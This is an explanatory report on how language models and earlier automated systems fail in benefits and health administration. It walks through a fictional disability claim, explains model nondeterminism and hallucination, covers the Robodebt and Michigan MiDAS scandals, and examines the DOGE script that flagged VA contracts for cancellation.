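# Language models in health, welfare and other life-critical administration: how they fail and who answers for it

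## What administrative decisions are and where language models enter them

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, or by a contractor acting for it, that settles what a person may receive or must do. For example, a benefits office grants or refuses a disability pension, an immigration ministry grants or refuses asylum, and an insurer working for the state agrees or declines to pay for an operation. Officials make millions of these decisions, mostly from a case file of forms, medical notes, interview records and letters. Public bodies have recently begun to give parts of this work to language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude, which are systems trained on large amounts of text that produce new text in response to instructions. A wrong output can deprive someone of care, income or protection, so it matters which parts of the work the software did and which parts people did.

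In most administrative decisions, someone gathers evidence into a file, an official applies a rule to it, the agency gives its reasons, and the person affected can appeal. The reasons are there largely to make the appeal possible. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) points out that administrative law in most democracies requires agencies to give reasons for consequential decisions and communicate them to the people affected, who can then contest the decisions.

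### One claim from start to finish

Ruth Calder is an invented claimant, aged 54, who worked in a hospital laundry for nineteen years and stopped in January 2026 with a damaged spine. She applies for disability insurance from the US Social Security Administration. Her application follows the agency's real process, as officials described it in slides from the National Academies' workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), which covered how AI is changing the medical records that reach the agency.

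A local field office checks the non-medical conditions, chiefly Calder's work record. The claim then goes to her state's disability office, where an examiner requests records from every doctor and hospital she names. The records arrive by data exchange, portal upload, post or fax. Suppose they come to 900 pages. The examiner works through five questions. Is Calder earning more than the limit, $1,690 a month in 2026? Does she have a severe impairment that has lasted, or will last, at least twelve months? Does it match an entry in the official list of impairments? If so, she qualifies at once. If not, can she still do her old job? If she cannot, could she adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience?

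The last two questions depend on an estimate of the most she can still do in a workplace. Suppose the key evidence is a physiotherapist's note, on page 640 of the file, that she can stand for twenty minutes at a time. The agency's rules require objective findings from a doctor or another listed professional to establish an impairment, so the note cannot establish hers. Once the file contains such findings, though, the examiner must consider all relevant evidence, including the note. Calder then gets a letter with the outcome and the reasons. If the answer is no, she can ask the state office to reconsider, and after that she can take the case to a federal administrative law judge.

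A language model can be used at any of these points, and possibly before the claim exists. An AI scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, may have written page 640. The model's text then enters the file as evidence, perhaps unmarked, and one of the workshop's questions was how the agency might identify such text. At the field office, a model can transcribe the interview. At the state office, it can summarise the 900 pages, find the passage of policy that covers standing, or recommend an answer to the five questions. If the recommendation takes effect without anyone having to approve it, the model has decided the claim. If someone must approve it first (human review), the outcome depends on how closely that person checks it. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead them to reject it, which is known as automation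 bias. Finally, a model can write the letter, and may give reasons that differ from those of the person who made the decision.

The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), from its task force on AI and disability benefits, describes a tool called IMAGEN that some state examiners use to organise medical records and highlight key evidence. The task force described IMAGEN as natural language processing and predictive analytics, and generative AI, which includes language models, as something the Social Security Administration was still exploring. Agency officials told the task force that they might use generative AI to help write determinations and to help staff find and understand policy.

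Opinions differ on how risky summarising is. Harris's presentation to Colorado legislators, *AI in Government & what happens without explainability* (2025), argues for strict limits on language models but classes summarising documents as a low-risk use. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists a tool for "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The department's label fits a file like Calder's better, because an examiner who reads two pages instead of 900 decides the claim on whatever those two pages include.

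### Why agencies want the help

The case for adoption starts with how badly the present system serves people. The US Social Security Administration receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that between 2017 and mid-2024, the backlog of initial claims grew from 523,000 to 1.2 million, and the wait for a first decision grew from 110 days to 231. By April 2026 the backlog had fallen to 852,875 and the processing time to 194.7 days, according to the agency's own figures, even though its permanent full-time staff had shrunk by 15% since 2024. These figures don't show that AI contributed to the improvement. Half a year is also still a long time to live without an income. The appeals backlog, meanwhile, grew by over 73,000 cases between January 2025 and February 2026, according to CBPP (2026), a Washington research group.

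The files are also growing. One claimant's records can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80% of them unstructured, and by one estimate half of the evidence repeats reports of earlier visits. Software that can go through such a file in minutes has an obvious appeal. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* gives complex records and limited staff as the reasons for paying to improve IMAGEN.

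The human decisions are not a reliable benchmark either. For many years some of the agency's judges granted 10% of appeals and others granted 90%. The agency has narrowed this gap, partly with data analytics, but has not closed it. Claimants assigned to severe judges suffer a kind of error that software did not cause, so any fair test of a language model has to compare it with how officials actually decide. The task force accepted much of this but still warned that AI would not fix a backlog caused by understaffing and staff turnover.

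Many governments already use generative AI. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) surveyed 36 mostly wealthy countries, not including the United States and Germany. Of these, 64% reported using generative AI in government for at least one purpose, and 42% used it to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 US federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI of every kind, 445 of them high-impact.

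### Rules, scores and generated text

Public bodies used software to decide claims long before language models existed, and people often lump all these systems together as "AI" in public debate. Rystrøm and colleagues classify the systems by what an outsider can inspect.

A fixed-rule system applies conditions that a programmer has written down, such as "if monthly earnings exceed $1,690, refuse at the first question." Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS, works this way. Such systems can be badly wrong, usually because someone coded the policy incorrectly, and thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow by reading them. But the error is in a specific line that a patient auditor can find.

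A statistical risk score gets its rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its designers fitted a formula (a logistic regression) to old child welfare records, which gave each fact about a family a weight, and the tool combines the weighted facts into a score. No programmer wrote a rule about any particular kind of family, but auditors can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. Other scores come from more complex models whose workings even experts cannot usefully inspect.

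A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes in the prompt (the written instructions and material for the task) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Suppose the draft on Calder has reached "The claimant is", and the model gives "able" a probability of 52% and "unable" 45%. The rest of the paragraph will follow from whichever word the software picks, and will probably read well either way.

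The probabilities come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, usually at an outside company that did not have disability claims in mind. None of those numbers represents how long a person can stand. The code that runs the model only multiplies the numbers and picks the tokens, and it is the same whether the answer is yes or no, so nobody can point to the line that refused Calder. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace the logic step by step when an ordinary database query gives an odd result, whereas the reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit. An official can ask the model for its reasons, but the same process generates that answer too, and it may not name what caused the first output.

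### Why the same file can give different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. Software usually picks the next token at random, weighted by probability, so a second run can produce "unable" where the first produced "able". A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

Even then the output can change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company (LLM stands for large language model), traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can alter the order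 of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied they can change which one ranks first. Calder's answer could in principle depend on how many other people were using the service that minute. Engineers can remove this source of variation, though most services have not done so.

How much this matters depends on the question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave three models 500 hard legal disputes, 20 times each, at temperature zero. Depending on the model, the chosen winner changed at least once in 10.6% to 50.4% of the disputes. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found that they weighed the arguments differently, but found no unsound analysis in any of them. Those models are now old, and judges had also split on the disputes. Newer tests on more settled questions found much steadier answers.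 In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), models chose the same answer in all three runs on 92% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that leading models from different companies agreed with one another 99.7% of the time on medical, financial and academic decisions under clear rules. Calder's first question can also be decided by clear rules, but her last two require weighing evidence, so answers to them are likely to vary more.

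Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on eligibility rules, and two refused the same eligible veteran on every run. Accuracy also varied with the model version and the wording of the prompt, and some results failed to replicate six weeks later. The paper recommends coded rules as the remedy, so it is not neutral, but an agency that rents its model from a supplier does face the risk that the system may change without anyone at the agency changing it.

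### What can go wrong

A *hallucination* is content that a language model states as fact but that is false or absent from its source material, such as the line in Calder's summary about daily two-mile walks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 models that anyone can download and run, using questions about things that appeared nowhere in the documents. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, every model that could take that much text exceeded 10%, and a 900-page file would probably be even longer. Roig works for an AI vendor, used artificial documents and did not test the best commercial models, so the rise with length is more informative than the exact rates.

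An *omission* is a relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. If page 640 is missing from the summary, nothing in the summary looks wrong, and the examiner would have to open the file to notice. Roig also found that finding facts and avoiding inventing them are separate abilities, so a model with a low hallucination rate may still omit relevant facts.

*Truncated input* produces a similar result. Models accept a limited amount of text, and the surrounding software may cut a file to fit. If it passes on only the first 600 pages, the model may summarise those pages without error but omit the rest. The fault then lies with whoever wrote or configured the software, and a better model would not fix the problem.

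*Inconsistent treatment of like cases* means that two people with the same relevant facts get different outcomes. When the differences follow sex, ethnicity, disability or another shared trait, the failure is *bias between groups*. This bias can occur without a language model. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a coded rule against more than six months' continuous unemployment, which could shut out women who took maternity leave. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that disabled people are few in most datasets and often not identified as disabled, so systems that learn from typical cases are liable to misjudge them.

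*Errors repeated at scale* are a consequence of uniformity. A severe judge harms only the people who come before that judge, but one faulty prompt can affect every claim in the country. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to advise any business owner who asked, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Reducing inconsistency can make this failure worse, because a more consistent system repeats each mistake across more cases. However, an error that affects everyone in the same way is easier to detect, and an agency that finds it can reopen all the affected cases together.

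### Three duties

Accountability for a decision like Calder's involves three duties. Someone must give a faithful explanation of the decision, meaning one that identifies what actually produced it. Someone must correct the decision if it is wrong and look for other people harmed by the same fault. And someone must bear the cost, which otherwise falls on Calder as months without income. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody can be made to carry out these duties.

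When an examiner reads the file and signs the letter, all three duties fall on one agency. When the agency uses a language model, one company may have trained it, another may host it, a contractor may have written the prompt, and the examiner may have seen only the summary. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that each has only partial control over the outcome. Much then depends on the audit trail, the stored record of inputs, prompts, model version, outputs and human edits. Running Calder's file through the system again is a poor substitute for that record, because the model may have changed since, and even the same model may give a different answer.

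Few governments have routine checks that would reveal such faults. Of 36 OECD countries, 11 audit their AI systems after putting them into use, and 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. In the United States, Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the information on risk controls that government rules require.

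## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: automated failures before language models

In the 2010s, Australia and the US state of Michigan both used software to find people who had supposedly taken too much in benefits, and both wrongly accused very large numbers of people. Neither system contained a language model; both applied fixed rules that an official could have written out in plain words. The two cases show how well governments explain, correct and pay for wrong decisions when the software is easy to understand.

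### Income averaging in Australia

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights they covered, and compared the result with the income each person had reported. This method is called income averaging, and the programme became known as Robodebt, as the Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

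Suppose Liam Hart, an invented warehouse worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first thirteen fortnights of the tax year. He then loses his job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining thirteen, when he earns nothing and truthfully reports zero income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. Hart is therefore entitled to the full A$600 each fortnight, and he receives it.

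The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year. The department's system divides this by 26 and treats Hart as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefit. On those earnings his benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over thirteen fortnights, although Hart owes nothing.

The arithmetic is correct, but an annual figure cannot distinguish the first worker from a second who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hid it while on benefit for 13 of them. Both would have the same annual total, but the second really would owe A$5,850. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the public inquiry into the scheme, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was particularly likely to be wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

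When the figures differed, the department left it to the recipient to explain why, although a government that claims a debt normally has to prove it. Anyone who did not supply enough information ended up with a debt, which the department could take out of later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Hart would have needed something like old payslips to clear himself, and the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry.

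Robodebt raised about 20,000 debts a week, roughly as many as officials working by hand had raised in a year, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney who gave evidence to the inquiry, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The Federal Court put the number of people at about 433,000. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from them, and about 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million.

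### Ignored warnings and late compensation

The government had legal warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials told the responsible ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the document and agreed that work should continue. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. The Federal Court took this chronology from the report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence.

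People who appealed to a tribunal often won. According to Carney, its first level ruled against the method in around 210 cases, but hearings there were closed and reasons unpublished. The government appealed none of these rulings. An appeal would have produced a public ruling that might have applied to everyone, and the Royal Commission found that officials had deliberately avoided one. Carney also calculated that only about one false debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. People first had to go through internal reviews, and the department often refused to issue the formal decision they needed to seek outside review.

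The scheme ended after a recipient sued. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court found the method unlawful, because an average is not evidence of what a person earned in any particular fortnight. A class action brought the first compensation, A$112 million, in 2021. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said "one should usually choose a stuff-up" over a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021).

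The Royal Commission then obtained the internal documents. It reported in July 2023, with 57 recommendations and a sealed chapter recommending that individuals be referred for civil and criminal prosecution. Many of the documents had not been available to the victims' lawyers in 2021, and they supported a much more serious claim, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims sought to reopen the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new one of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to the A$112 million. Justice Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". Because the parties settled, no court tried the claim against the officials.

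Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that A$475 million of the new money is compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of their losses and perhaps receive more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Carney puts the total repaid, written off and paid in settlements at A$2.4 billion.

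### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt because it accused people of fraud as well as debt. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency and its contractors began building it in 2011, and the agency wanted the software to settle as many parts of a claim as possible. MiDAS used logic trees, which are branching sets of conditions. It made a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). An unreturned questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud, which requires intent, because the claimant may never have received it.

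From October 2013 to August 2015 the system made many of these findings with no human check, on cases that went back as far as 2007, as Government Technology reported. A finding ended benefits at once and added a penalty of four times the disputed sum. Some fines reached $100,000, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The agency then took money from wages and tax refunds. Most people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). That case was at an early stage, when judges work from the claimants' allegations, but the state auditor separately found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, as Open Minds reported in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

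Even people who responded in time could lose money. Grant Bauserman had collected about six months of benefits, all of which he was entitled to, when the agency accused him of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not look at his evidence until September 2015, when it declared its findings void and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court described his case in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

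The first official review covered 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 93% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44% of those in which an investigator was also involved. By the agency's account, most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud, so the software had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, which carried the heavy penalty.

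The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, though the cases sent to them may have differed from the rest. They still left many errors, and an earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain why. The agency had by then reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so a person who worked for six weeks and then claimed for seven appeared to have been working throughout. Even a careful investigator would get the wrong answer in such a case by applying this rule. Robodebt made the same mistake but averaged income over a longer period.

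The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in August 2015. In 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing, among other things, not to collect money while an appeal was pending. Bauserman and others had sued for compensation in 2015, and the state argued first that they had filed too late and then that the constitution gave them no right to damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is no right at all. Two of the dissenters said that only the legislature can create a right to sue for money. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

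The settlement covers only a small part of those accused. To be included, people had to have paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, 2023). About 3,000 people qualify, and they will get back more than the agency took, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Other reports give far larger figures, but they measure different things. An Associated Press (2017) story counts "at least 20,000" victims, while WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports 44,000 reversed cases.

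| Published figure | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20,000 | Associated Press | People wrongly accused, as reported after the first review, which had reversed 20,965 cases |
| About 40,000 | Michigan Public | People wrongly accused, as reported in 2023. In early 2017 the agency gave the same number for everyone whose case was under review, whether or not the finding was wrong |
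| About 44,000 | WKAR | Cases reversed by August 2017. One person could have several |
| About 3,000 | Carr | People in the 2024 settlement |

### Why a readable rule did not bring quick redress

Robodebt's rule divided income evenly over the fortnights, but the statute required using what the person earned in each fortnight. A lawyer can see the conflict by comparing the two. Government lawyers did so in 2014, before the scheme had raised any debts, and the Federal Court's ruling five years later relied on the same conflict. In Michigan, the US Department of Labor could forbid quarterly averaging because it was a definite practice, and the state agency could then search for the cases that depended on it. If a language model had instead read Liam Hart's file and written that he was overpaid, a court could still have found that he owed nothing. But without a written rule to examine, it would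 have had much more trouble establishing whether the same fault had affected anyone else.

Robodebt's victims waited more than four years for a ruling, and Michigan's waited more than eight for a settlement. Australian officials kept the scheme's workings secret, so even the experienced barrister and the legal aid solicitors who challenged it in the Federal Court lacked the details, as Carney notes. Michigan's claimants spent seven years establishing that they could sue for damages. The complexity of the software had little to do with these delays, and the same obstacles could arise just as easily with a language model.

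### What Australia has changed

Australia has since rebuilt much of its system for reviewing government decisions, and a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. The tribunal can publish anonymised reasons for important rulings, which makes it harder for a department to keep losing cases without the public knowing. Its president must tell ministers about faults that recur across cases, and a department that receives such a referral has three months to report what it has done. A 2025 law requires agency staff to assist the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, though not how the program works.

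The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit the systems. The government consulted on a framework in November 2024 and promised in July 2026 to develop one. It rejected a proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so those documents could still conceal how a future scheme works.

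Carney tests the reforms by imagining a new programme with all of Robodebt's features except that it is lawful, or one that relies on a large language model. The courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law, which would not work against a scheme that was lawful but factually wrong. Carney thinks the new tribunal is well designed to correct individual errors. But if only one case in 2,000 reaches it, while the software makes thousands of decisions a week, most of the harm will happen before anyone notices a pattern.

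Carney traces the deeper causes to the budget process. Cabinet requires departments to find savings. The department that delivers welfare payments doesn't set welfare policy, which belongs to another department, so it can save money mainly by running services more cheaply or enforcing the rules more strictly. Automated debt recovery appears to offer a way to do both. The reforms leave this pressure in place. Governments also keep large savings measures secret until they announce them, so they tend to consult the people affected after making the main decisions.

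A thought experiment can't prove that the reforms will fail, and the tribunal's new powers have had little time to work. Recent experience is mixed. After a 2024 ruling about how to assign earnings to fortnights, the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. In another programme, a change in the law in April 2022 made cancelling unemployment payments discretionary, but an automated system kept cancelling them as if it were compulsory. Officials paused the cancellations ten months after recognising the problem, which the tribunal had not detected. This supports Carney's view that a system that relies on individual complaints will miss serious faults.

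Carney therefore proposes a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints. The public would have a right to see the algorithms, and the government would build its own if suppliers refused to disclose theirs. Publishing Robodebt's algorithm would have let almost anyone see that it averaged annual income over 26 fortnights. Disclosure would reveal much less about a language model, so the regulator would have to test it on real files.

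## The language model that sorted US veterans' health contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script that used a language model to flag US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts that the government could cancel. The script labelled the contracts it classed as inessential "MUNCHABLE". Lavingia had nearly fifteen years' experience in software and none in health care or government. DOGE was a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for more than 9 million veterans, and it pays private companies for much of the work that supports their care.

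These decisions differ from decisions on benefit claims because they affect patients indirectly. When the VA stops paying a company to service hospital equipment, veterans get no letter explaining why and cannot appeal. Outsiders know how the script worked mainly because ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

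An executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA says it has 76,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could do this by hand. He started work on 17 March, finished a first version of the script the next day with help from AI, and spent the rest of his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

### Two passes over the first few pages

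The script sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to the model twice, with different instructions. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's analysis, reproduces much of the wording of those instructions.

In the first pass, the model had to extract ten items, including the contract number, the supplier, a short description and the total value in dollars, and write "Not found" for any that were missing.

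In the second pass, the model received the same 10,000 characters and had to classify the contract. It was told to spare Level 0, which was direct patient care such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1, which was necessary consultants whose work the VA's own staff could not take over. It was told to mark as munchable anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", anything employees could easily do instead, and any diversity, equity and inclusion programme. The instructions then listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection to spare and 23 "soft services" to cancel.

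A general instruction preceded both passes and included some of the rules for deciding what was "munchable", even though the first pass only collected facts. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions like these can confuse a model.

ProPublica describes the model only as an older, general-purpose one from OpenAI. Lavingia said he had to use what the VA already had under contract. A comment in the code gives "token limits" as the reason for cutting the text. This puzzled the experts, because OpenAI models could by then take more than 50 times as much text.

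### Where the errors came from

The model's most obvious errors were in the contracts' dollar values. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the script sometimes supplied an outdated version of a contract, so the model copied a figure that no longer applied, and that in other cases the model picked an irrelevant number off the page. Neither cause fully explains why $34 million came up so often. The script didn't need a language model to find these values, because the public database USASpending already held them.

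A simple check would also have exposed the problem, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million each would total $37.4 billion. Earlier that month, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025) had put the total value of those 585 contracts at about $1.8 billion. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the wrong values.

The cut at 10,000 characters caused a different kind of error, because the opening pages of a government contract contain little about the work itself. The model was instructed to cancel diversity programmes but flagged very few contracts on that ground, and procurement experts thought the opening pages were unlikely to mention such programmes. For one contract, the model filled every field with "Not found" on the first pass, but on the second pass it still classified the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract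 is for administrative or related support services".

That contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. Its text describes the lifts as "critical safety devices", but the model received only the first 10,000 characters and may not have received that sentence. The prompt allowed "N/A" only for modifications to existing contracts, so the model had no way to answer that it could not tell. A few lines of ordinary code could have sent every contract with empty fields to a person to read.

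Other errors came from terms that Lavingia had not defined. He told the model to cancel whatever wasn't "directly supporting patient care", but did not say how direct the support had to be. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices because connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That was a reasonable reading of the instruction, but the criterion was flawed, because a modern hospital cannot treat patients for long without a network. Lavingia also asked the model whether maintenance prices seemed reasonable, without giving it any prices for comparison.

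Some of the model's instructions conflicted. It was told to keep contracts for maintaining critical medical equipment but cancel "healthcare technology management", which is hospitals' term for work that includes maintaining medical equipment. It was told to keep necessary consultants but cancel "Consulting & Research Services". It was also told to mark contract modifications "N/A" but cancel extensions for renovation work, even though agencies usually extend a contract by modifying it.

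The errors on audits are harder to blame on the prompt alone. Lavingia had listed the audits to keep, including compliance audits of medical billing, under the heading "IMPORTANT EXCEPTIONS". The model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as soft services. In one justification, it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but recommended cancellation anyway.

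The model also flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their type of work, such as call centres, training and basic IT support, as easy to bring in-house. Neither the contracts nor the prompt contained the information about staff, skills and costs needed to judge whether a hospital could take over the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that such services are often cheaper to buy, and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients. The VA also had a hiring freeze at the time and aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs.

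Lavingia accepted that some of the work might be better left to contractors. According to diary extracts in the blog post *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*, security rules had stopped him from installing basic programming tools on his government laptop, and he wrote that he was "realizing why so much of it was outsourced".

People who had seen earlier results added three corrections to the prompt, under a heading about "past analysis errors". All three told the model to flag more contracts for cancellation. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that a previous version was not aggressive enough. None of the corrections concerned a contract that the script had wrongly flagged. A newer model could have read whole contracts and would probably have copied fewer wrong figures, but such one-sided corrections would push any model towards flagging too many contracts.

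### What the VA cancelled

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with those contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

The VA took the same position. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the use of AI to vet contracts a "commonsense precedent" and said that career experts, contracting officials and senior staff had reviewed each decision. He also said that the cancellations would not harm care and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the script.

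By June 2025, ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts the script had flagged. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another paid Columbia University to analyse blood samples for a VA research project, and a third provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. Some of these contracts may have been cancelled for other reasons, because the VA was already cancelling hundreds of contracts before Lavingia arrived.

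DOGE staff drew up the first large list in February, picking out more than 870 contracts and focusing on those categorised as "consulting" or "research", according to a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review. VA employees often objected that the contracts paid for vital work, but VA leaders cut them anyway, then paused some of the cancellations. In early March the VA announced the reduced list of 585. Lavingia wrote his script about two weeks later, so it cannot have produced either list.

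Critics of the cuts often treated these events as one. Government Executive reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objected to using AI to "identify keywords in the contract" and then cutting wholesale. His description fits the February selection by category better than it fits Lavingia's script.

The same caution applies to reports of harm. At a June 2025 forum in Congress covered by ProPublica, Benjamin Ambrose said that under a contract since cancelled, he had fixed faults between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He said nobody was left at the VA to do this work and some veterans were "being locked out forever". The harm he described is serious, but ProPublica's report does not connect it with the script.

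### The counts and the inspector general

Congress struggled to find out which contracts the VA had cancelled. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, members of Congress complained to the VA secretary, Doug Collins, that VA staff had at first refused to release any list because the decisions were still "pre-decisional". The list that VA staff sent in May included at least 80 contracts that had ended under the previous administration, according to the House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*.

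On 13 June 2025, Blumenthal and Angus King, an independent senator, wrote to the VA's inspector general to request an investigation (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025). They asked how the cancellations had affected veterans and what part career experts had played. They also asked what instructions Lavingia had received, who had approved his code, which of the contracts he identified had been cancelled, and whether the use of AI had broken any law or policy.

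The inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion "for convenience", meaning that the government judged ending them to be in its own interest. The VA had at first reported $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*.

The published counts measure different things:

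| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than 870 | Contracts that VA leaders first told staff to cancel |
| March 2025 | 585 | Contracts the VA announced it was cancelling |
| May 2025 | More than 445 | Contracts the VA listed for Congress as "terminated and closed" |
| June 2025 | 655 | Cancelled contracts identified by Democratic members of the Senate committee |
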